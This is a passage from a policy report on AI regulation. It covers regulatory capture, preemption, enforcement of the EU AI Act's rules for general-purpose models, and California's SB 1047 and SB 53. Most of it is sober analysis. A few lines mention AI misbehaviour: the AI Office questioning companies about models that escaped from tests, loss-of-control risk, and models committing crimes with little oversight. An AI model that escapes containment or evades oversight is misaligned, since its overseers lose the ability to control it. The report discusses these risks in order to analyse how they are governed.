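| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to celebrated executives and to people who build AI |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles; events held jointly with news outlets |

Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The experts' main fear was closer to corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation, than to Stigler's example of the airlines, in which regulation kept out new competitors.

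Some interviewees worried that voluntary commitments and company safety frameworks would set the agenda for legislation. Something like this later happened in California, where SB 53 required large developers to publish frameworks of a kind that several already had. Supporters of the normal view see this as voluntary promises becoming law, while people worried about capture see it as companies shaping the rules that govern them. Choosing between these accounts requires knowing whether the companies' version displaced a better rule that could have passed. Wei and colleagues say that such agenda-setting is not always harmful.

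The table counts the interviews in which a channel came up, so it cannot show how much policy changed. The sample was small and not random, and the questions were about harmful influence. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it is to agree on a baseline. Most of them did not think industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many disliked how much influence it had.

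Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms and urged policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. Companies and governments most often justified these by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, complaining about red tape, or appealing to the national interest. However, one of the most common categories was "elusion of law", which includes violations and contentious readings of existing privacy, copyright, antitrust and labour law. A company can break a privacy law without changing it, so many of the 249 instances would need further evidence to count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

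Influence over research is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) illustrates this with an article calling for evidence-based AI policy. It reports that five of the article's 17 authors had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose, and that one of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. The article's advice could still be sound, but a government that waits for research should know who funds it.

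### Lobbying as ordinary politics

A good reply to much of this is that companies know things officials need to know. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange was represented by former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. These representatives mixed helpful information with points that suited the company, and a committee that refused to hear them would have lost the helpful information too. Another interviewee thought companies might sincerely want workable rules, because badly designed regulation is bad for business.

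Democracies also pass laws through compromise. Carpenter and Moss note that some people would measure the public interest by what elected majorities repeatedly decide. They think deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, which can depart from the law it is meant to carry out. On this view, dropping a clause from a bill in committee is ordinary politics rather than capture.

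The reply is weaker when hardly anyone besides industry is taking part. By one count that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. A policy executive at a European think tank said that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and in technology these are often dominant companies with a stake in the outcome.

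Some people conclude that governments should not create a powerful AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI companies could gain influence over a central regulator, and that capture need not involve corruption. It also expects pressure from groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry. This usefully corrects accounts in which only technology companies lobby. But the risk of capture is a poor reason to give up on regulation when deregulation may be what an industry is lobbying for. Moss and Carpenter argue that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, but suspect that strong capture is far less common.

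### When a higher government removes a rule

A higher level of government can override even a timely and independent law. Carpenter and Moss describe preemption as a favourite means of deregulation under President George W. Bush. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that certain state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal thrifts (savings institutions). Those laws might not have prevented the mortgage-driven financial crisis that followed, but the states could not apply them to those lenders.

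The worry is that removing rules is easier than replacing them. Legislators who want no regulation can vote with those who want different regulation to displace state laws. Once those laws are gone, the opponents of regulation have what they wanted and little reason to negotiate a substitute. The country also loses a source of evidence, because states can no longer try different rules and copy what works.

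The case for one national standard is just as serious. A developer typically trains one model and sells it across the country, so a state that regulates its training or testing in practice regulates for the whole country. People in Ohio, for example, would be affected by California's rules but can't vote for the legislators who write them. Each state could also adopt its own definition of a frontier model, its own audit requirements and its own deadline for reporting the same incident. A large company could hire lawyers to help it comply with all of these rules, but a small one might struggle, and both would spend money on paperwork that they could have spent on safety.

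A single standard could be stricter as well as clearer. A federal regulator could draw on classified intelligence and on government scientists who understand nuclear and biological weapons. Its rules would also cover developers in states that would never pass their own AI law. The EU similarly centralised regulation of general-purpose models by setting the same duties across its member states and having the AI Office enforce them.

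The effects of federal preemption depend on its type and timing. A federal "floor" sets a minimum and lets states demand more, which protects people everywhere but leaves companies with several sets of rules. A "ceiling" forbids states to go further, so companies get uniform rules, but any mistake in those rules affects the whole country. A statute can displace state laws on the day its own duties begin, or do so immediately and leave the new duties for later. Supporters of a strict national standard have good reason to insist that state laws stay in force until the federal duties begin, and to be wary of measures such as President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws if no comparable federal duties accompany them.

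### Remedies that get in each other's way

Suppose Congress responded to a serious incident by passing a national AI law within six months, using text that the leading companies had helped draft and displacing every state law on the subject. Someone who worried mainly about lag would be relieved. Someone who worried about capture would want to know who chose the thresholds and why. A Californian who had campaigned for SB 53 would ask whether the new law was stronger than the one it replaced.

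Automatic triggers are one way to reduce regulatory lag, but whoever sets the trigger decides which companies escape it. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act, which would have narrowed the definition of an advanced model. A rule with thresholds raised in this way could take effect on time and still not cover the models that mattered.

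Countering capture requires independence from industry, through public funding for research, disclosure of lobbying, and more access for outsiders. Much of this takes time. Wei and colleagues admit that consulting more people can slow policy down, and say that researchers may need to find new ways to consult them quickly enough to keep up with AI.

The remedy for preemption is to protect lower-level rules by law, for example with a clause in federal law that lets states set stricter rules. Such a clause would protect badly designed state laws as well as good ones, and many legislatures would have to update their definitions whenever the technology changed.

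Better technical staff in government would help with all of these problems. Bengio and colleagues want experts in government so that regulators can act quickly, while Wei and colleagues want them so that officials can rely less on information from companies. States that kept their own laws would also need such experts and would be competing with AI companies to hire them.

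## Whether binding rules arrived and can be enforced: the EU's rules for general-purpose models

Ordinary governance should be most able to handle advanced AI in the European Union, which comes closer than any other case from these years to meeting all four conditions for keeping pace. By August 2026 the EU had a statute for the most capable models, one authority in charge of it, and the power to fine companies that broke it. The doubts are mostly about who wrote the detailed rules and whether the authority has enough people to enforce them.

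### How the rules got into the Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by what people use it for. Software that ranks job applicants would face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. A general-purpose model can do both jobs, so it did not fit the scheme, and the proposal had no rules for it.

Governments began discussing general-purpose AI in 2022, but the EU's duties on model developers took shape only after ChatGPT came out that November. The European Parliament voted for a set of them in June 2023. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* credits the law with anticipating general-purpose models, since drafting began before ChatGPT, but this gives the 2021 text too much credit.

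The duties were nearly dropped again in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that would have left model developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Two promising start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. In December the negotiators agreed on a compromise with light duties for all general-purpose models, heavier ones for the most capable, and a code of practice to supply the detail. Parliament and the member states adopted the Act in 2024.

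These events support the view that institutions were adapting. Legislators noticed that their draft had missed an important technology and fixed the omission before the law passed, and three large governments failed to keep binding rules out. But the compromise postponed many hard questions. The Act required developers to assess and reduce systemic risk but gave little detail on how, so the people drafting the code, rather than legislators, had to argue that out.

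### What developers owe

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Linklaters (2025), in *EU AI Act General Purpose AI model rules now apply*, lists four duties:

- keep technical documentation on how the company developed, trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- tell the firms that build products on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
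- publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 requires providers whose models pose systemic risk to also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. A small firm that trains a modest model for translating contracts must have the documentation and the copyright policy. OpenAI must have those too, but it must also find out whether its model could help someone break into a hospital's network and, if so, reduce that risk.

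Both articles mostly regulate how a company manages risk. Neither sets a level of danger above which a company may not release a model, and a developer does not need a licence. The company judges whether its model is safe enough, and the AI Office can challenge that judgement afterwards.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, but companies got two more years to make older models comply. Developers replace their best models so often that this extension covered few of the most capable ones by the time enforcement began.

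### What signing the Code buys

The Code of Practice turns these duties into more specific commitments, in three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter commits companies to respecting website owners' machine-readable refusals when collecting training data, and to taking complaints from rights-holders. The longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must adopt a safety framework, identify and analyse the risks, apply safeguards, and report on them for as long as the model is in use.

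Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

The Commission offers companies that sign the Code a lighter burden and more legal certainty. But Linklaters notes that following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only harmonised standards, which are official technical standards, can do that, and the EU had not yet produced them for these duties.

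The more practical advantage for signatories is how the AI Office treats them. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) explains that the Commission promises signatories more trust in its guidelines, while companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and have to answer them in more detail. This gives companies a reason to sign only if the office does ask more of non-signatories like Meta.

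### Who shaped the Code

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code and invited about 1,000 participants to comment, including AI companies, academics, rights-holders and campaign groups. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but the final text came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect.

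The most disputed change concerned risks to fundamental rights. The early drafts required every provider of a systemic-risk model to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that providers could choose to consider.

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that assessing and reducing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, by Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025), had signatories from the centre-right, liberal, green and social democratic groups. Carme Artigas had led the negotiations for the member states. These people were best placed to say what the legislators had meant, though their memory of the deal may differ from its text.

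Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl complained more broadly in April 2025 that AI companies had privileged access to the drafting. The drafters met model providers in separate workshops, while most other participants had to rely on large online meetings and written comments.

The Act gives the drafters a defence on both points. It lets the AI Office invite model providers to help draw up a code, and gives civil society, academics and others a supporting role. The companies also know best which tests they can run. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants, so the drafters had a reason in the text to treat discrimination differently from, say, expert help with a biological weapon. But the same definition mentions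 effects on fundamental rights, which supports the legislators' objection.

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is easier to apply here than to most AI policy, because the drafters worked from a statute, which can serve as the baseline for the public interest. On fundamental rights, the third draft arguably departed from the statute in a way that reduced companies' work.

It is hard to show that companies deliberately caused the change. Meta and Google had attacked the drafts in public, and the separate workshops gave companies a chance to argue their case, but the drafters could have reached the same result from the definition alone. Settling the question would require a record of what each company asked for in those workshops and how the drafters responded.

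The final text also makes strong capture unlikely, though industry may have weakened one part of the Code. It kept mandatory work on four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also restored part of what the third draft had removed by requiring companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify other systemic risks a model may pose. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that Brando Benifei, who had signed the letter of protest, and his fellow MEP Michael McNamara called the result a "compromise" and a first level of protection, though they worried about how the Commission would implement it.

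Meta's refusal to sign the Code shows that at least one large company disliked it. The refusal is weaker evidence that the Code is strict, because a company may reject even a mild rule in the hope of having none at all.

### What the AI Office can do

For the first year, the AI Office had no power to compel companies to comply with its requests. This limit became obvious in 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to it. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation had come at short notice. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, could say only that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

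Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers:

| Article | Power | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Information | Demand documents and answers from a provider |
| 92 | Evaluation | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code |
| 93 | Measures | Require compliance or safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

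Christoph estimates that a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The EU's maximum fines are higher for breaches of its data protection law (4%) and its Digital Services Act (6%), which regulates online platforms. But he notes that central enforcement avoids a weakness of the data protection law, which depends on 27 countries' authorities, some of them short of staff.

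A company can also be fined for misleading the office or refusing access to a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that this covers wrong or incomplete answers to a request for information. The provision matters a great deal because regulators get most of their information from the companies.

The European Commission has broad power to evaluate general-purpose models. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to ask for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), access to the infrastructure that runs the model, and the means to inspect and alter the model's internal state while it runs. Evaluators can get at least as much access as the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do.

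If an outside expert carries out the evaluation, the Commission has to consider the expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution against capture, but it may be awkward in practice because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for or with the companies that make them.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the same rules let the Commission keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings. Ordinary cases will take longer. A company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it, and it has the right to see the evidence in the Commission's file.

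The Commission adopted these procedures on 20 July 2026, and they came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). That was eight days after the enforcement date, which had been public for two years. The delay did no obvious harm, but it suggests that the Commission was finishing its preparations at the last moment.

The AI Office intends to talk with companies first and to use its formal powers in cases that talks do not resolve. On a page about the European Commission's enforcement powers, officials describe "technical compliance dialogues", or discussions with a company about how it assesses and reduces risk, as their "first tool of choice". They add that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because these talks would continue and perhaps intensify.

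Regulators ordinarily start with talks. A company that expects a fair hearing is more likely to admit a problem early, and the AI Office can learn how the models work before it has to defend a decision in court. The company can also offer commitments during the talks that the Commission then makes binding, as it does in competition cases. But because the talks are private, outsiders cannot tell whether they are productive or lenient.

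### How many people do the work

The AI Office's safety unit, which evaluates the most advanced models, had 36 people when the enforcement powers began, according to The Next Web. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had earlier told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027.

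The figures are all small, and they probably differ because people counted at different times or included different posts. About 40 people have to follow the safety work of every company with a systemic-risk model, across weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Each subject calls for different expertise, and a single full evaluation could occupy several specialists for weeks.

In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Pour Demain campaigns for strong enforcement, so its figure is not neutral, but even the Commission's plans for 2027 would leave the two units well short of it.

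Recruitment was slow from the start. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office had attracted some excellent researchers, including some from Google, Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute, but still had no head for its safety unit. It also had no lead scientific adviser, though applications had closed in December 2024. By August 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser.

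The scientific panel meant to advise the AI Office was also late. Under the Act, the panel can warn the office about systemic risks, which would have been useful from the day the duties began. When enforcement started a year later, the panel's 60 experts had only "recently" held their first meeting, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

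The Advisory Forum, which represents industry, civil society and academics, took even longer to set up. The Commission stopped taking applications in September 2025. By April 2026 the forum still did not exist, and 35 organisations and researchers protested in EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026). They called the forum the only formal mechanism that guarantees civil society a voice in carrying out the Act. The forum held its second meeting in November 2026.

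For most of the first year, companies had regular technical talks with the AI Office while civil society had no formal seat. Corporate Europe Observatory had complained of the same imbalance in the drafting of the Code, but this time the Act provided a remedy, which the Commission was slow to use. This does not prove regulatory capture, since a regulator has to talk to the firms it regulates and delays in Brussels are common.

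In Europe, the best evidence for the view that institutions lag behind AI is staffing. The rules and legal powers took effect on the dates legislators had set, but hiring did not keep pace, although the Commission had known those dates since 2024.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. His law firm represents model providers in the EU, so he is well placed to know. Other reports give later dates because the news came out gradually. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August. Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn that weekend, and the Commission said on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received them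 (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

The Commission did not name the recipients, which were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Accounts of what it asked differ, probably because all recipients received questions about copyright and transparency, while providers of models with systemic risk had to answer more. Mätzler says the Commission also asked those providers about their Article 55 duties. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises an interview with Virkkunen, similarly separates the copyright requests from questions to selected developers of the most advanced models.

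The Commission's safety questions were too specific for a company to answer well by sending a copy of its published safety framework. The Commission asked how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and how they protect the physical sites where models run. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

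The choice of recipients is harder to assess. Virkkunen said the requests left out some providers because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen, drawing on Agence Europe's reporting, writes that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. When asked about OpenAI and Anthropic in September, the Commission said it was in close contact with both but did not say whether either had received a formal request.

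This is arguably a good use of a small staff, since there is little point in formally sending a company questions it already answers. It also gives companies a reason to cooperate, as the Commission's guidelines had promised. But a company can be fined if its formal answer is false, so the leading developers may have faced weaker obligations than firms with less capable models.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about models that had escaped from tests, after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The Office asked both companies for more detail in November. Officials had described this sequence, in which they would turn to compulsion after talks failed.

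By late November 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine, a binding order or a formal evaluation under Article 92. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to European leaders from Pour Demain and two other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, with fines or by removing models from the market. They point out that the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results.

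Their second request matters more at this stage. Four months without a fine is not long by the Commission's standards. The EU's duties for very large online platforms began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months, but did not fine the company until December 2025. Nobody could reasonably have expected a fine under the AI Act by the end of 2026. A formal evaluation would have been more reasonable to hope for, because it needs no finding of wrongdoing and would test whether the AI Office can judge a frontier model for itself.

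Companies had changed some of their behaviour even without fines. OpenAI told Axios that it was publishing summaries of its training data to comply with the Act (*Europe's AI Act gets real*). Anyone can check whether a public summary exists, but it is much harder to find out whether a company has tested properly for loss of control.

### The rules that moved and the rules that stayed

The EU kept the dates for its model rules but postponed another large part of the same law, the rules for high-risk systems. In September 2025 Virkkunen still opposed a delay, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. Parliament and the member states adopted the AI amendments in July 2026, less than a month before most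 of the original high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as in employment, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

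The official reason for postponing the rules, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, was to have technical standards and other support in place first. This is believable, because a company that makes software for ranking job applicants would otherwise have had to meet requirements on accuracy and human oversight without an agreed way to show that it did. Developers of general-purpose models already had the Code for this purpose.

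The two sets of rules also have different enforcers. One office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. Member states were due to designate their authorities and contact points by August 2025, but Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. Central enforcement was in place, though it had staffing problems.

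These changes give some support to the normal view, because they show legislators learning as they go. The Omnibus delayed an unworkable requirement and added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content, a newly prominent abuse. Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026) describes the changes as "an iterative approach" that leaves the Act's basic structure intact.

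People who think institutions lag behind AI are complaining about exactly this lack of readiness. The EU passed a law, gave itself two or three years to prepare, and then needed another 12 to 16 months. Employers and schools kept adopting AI while the standards committees worked. The amendments may have been the best choice available in 2026, but they could still be evidence that governments had prepared badly since 2024.

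The argument that the delay reflects regulatory capture rests on who wanted it. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* reports that the Commission acted under pressure from the United States, among others. Consumer and civil society groups warned in BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that proposals in the package would weaken the Act. Companies benefited from more time. But the missing standards were a real problem, so meeting Carpenter and Moss's test would require showing that the delay went further than the problem required, or that companies had helped to cause it. Pressure from a foreign government also does not fit their definition neatly, unless companies had enlisted that government's help.

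The model rules are hard to explain as simple regulatory capture. They bind some of the richest companies in the world, most of them American, and they kept their original dates while rules that burden many smaller European firms were pushed back. Timing may be part of the explanation. By November 2025 the model duties already applied and most of the leading developers had signed the Code, so a delay would have meant suspending rules that were in force.

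The EU centralised the supervision of models, but it replaced possible national rules with binding rules of its own, so preemption has little to do with the European case. The Omnibus centralised supervision further by giving the AI Office authority over AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. During the negotiations, member states tried to narrow some of the office's freedom of action, as Stieffatre describes in *Second compromise on revision of AI Act*. The more immediate danger is that the office has taken on more work before hiring enough people for the work it already had.

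How serious the delay is depends on which dangers one worries about most. Someone worried about biological weapons or loss of control would say that the EU kept the more important half of its law on schedule. Narayanan and Kapoor, who worry mainly about deployment, would find the order odd, because the postponed rules govern how people use AI in places like hospitals, schools and workplaces. But they would not want all of those rules back, because they object to treating whole fields as high-risk.

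## Whether compromise weakened the rules: California's SB 1047 and SB 53

European legislators put broad duties into law and left the details to a code, whereas California's legislators wrote many of the details into SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires much less of the same companies. The drafts and committee analyses of the two bills show which duties were dropped, when, and sometimes why.

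### What SB 1047 would have required

The central duty in SB 1047 was to take reasonable care that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), gives several examples, including mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight.

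SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down promptly and publish a safety protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the tests the developer would run and the conditions for a shutdown. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

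Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for much besides training and testing. The EU's rules for general-purpose models contain no such ban.

Under SB 1047, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026. The attorney general could have sued over any violation and asked a court for an injunction or damages, though the largest fines would have applied only where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how its safety protocol compared with those of similar developers. A company could have followed its own protocol and still lost in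 court if that protocol was much weaker than its rivals'.

### What the amendments had already removed

Earlier versions of SB 1047 were stricter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill in June 2024, when it still created a Frontier Model Division to accredit auditors, review companies' yearly certifications and advise the attorney general. The bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. It also let the attorney general ask a court to order a model's deletion after harm or an imminent threat.

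In July, Anthropic asked Senator Wiener to drop the new agency and limit enforcement before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this in August. The final bill omitted the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges over false certifications, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". It also based fines on the cost of computing power alone, and covered companies that adapted someone else's model only if they spent more than $10 million doing so.

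Some of these changes fixed real defects. Courts have long experience with reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases, while nobody could give much assurance about a model that no one knew how to test fully. Losing the agency did more harm, because it would have given the state its own specialists. A nine-member board would have remained to approve audit rules and updated thresholds, but such a board is a poor substitute for staff who read companies' filings.

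One change made the bill stricter. The June version required a certificate from an accredited auditor starting in 2028, while the final version required yearly audits starting in 2026, though the state would not accredit the auditors.

### The campaign for and against

Google, Meta, OpenAI, trade associations and venture capital firms opposed SB 1047. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

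Eight of California's members of Congress also asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, a move that Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls unusual. They thought the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and relied on safety standards that did not exist yet. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, separately called it well-intentioned but ill informed.

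Supporters of SB 1047 included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk, who owned an AI company. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign, although most of their employers opposed the bill or had reservations. Even after getting many of the changes it asked for, Anthropic told him only that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and that it was not certain of this.

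Both sides commissioned polls, and the results depended heavily on the wording. In July, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 59% in favour of a bill that it described as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against after telling people that the bill would create a new agency to decide how companies could develop AI and could fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars. The Chamber's question was the more misleading, because the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power, or over $10 million if they were adapted from a covered model. But the institute's summary left out the bill's costs, and few respondents can have known the bill well enough to correct either description. The polls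 show that Californians liked the idea of safety testing, but they are weak evidence of what people thought of this particular bill.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he wanted safety protocols with "severe consequences for bad actors". He also rejected the argument that the state should not regulate a technology with national security implications.

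He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a model operated in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

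*Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, answered Newsom's veto message line by line. Mowshowitz wrote that most of the bill's safeguards amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. This understates the audits and the release ban, but it is a good description of SB 53, which Newsom later signed.

Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with SB 53. The law uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047 and imposes its main duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million, so it focuses even more on large developers. It also applies regardless of whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. The legislature even conceded Newsom's point in SB 53's findings, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and need further legislation.

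Newsom could reply that a rough threshold matters less when companies above it only have to publish documents. That is a reasonable defence of SB 53, but it suggests that he objected to the weight of SB 1047's duties at least as much as to which models it covered.

### The working group and the second bill

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. There was therefore some reason to suspect that Newsom wanted a convenient answer.

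The group's final report, published on 17 June 2025, was somewhat inconvenient for the industry. It compared AI companies' knowledge of their models with tobacco companies' knowledge that smoking caused cancer, and argued for disclosure so that AI companies could not hide dangers in the same way. It also supported independent evaluation, whistleblower protection, and incident reporting that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It recommended letting regulators change both the thresholds and what they measured, and warned against thresholds based on a company's size.

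Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January and expanded it to carry out these recommendations. In July the bill still included independent audits, although analysts at the California State Assembly explained that these would start only in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Amendments in early September removed them altogether. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this among a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The amendments also:

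- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- replaced the attorney general's power to update which developers the bill covered with yearly advice to the legislature;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

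Some of the numbers in SB 53 changed in the industry's favour, but the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk became stricter. The July version of the bill set it at death or serious injury to more than 100 people, and the final law lowered it to more than 50.

The following comparison uses the final text of both bills, including the version of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

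| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, costly adaptations of such models, and operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Testing | Test before use or release; no release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; no required tests and no release ban |
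| Shutdown | Ability to stop training and all copies the developer controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None; large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
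| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
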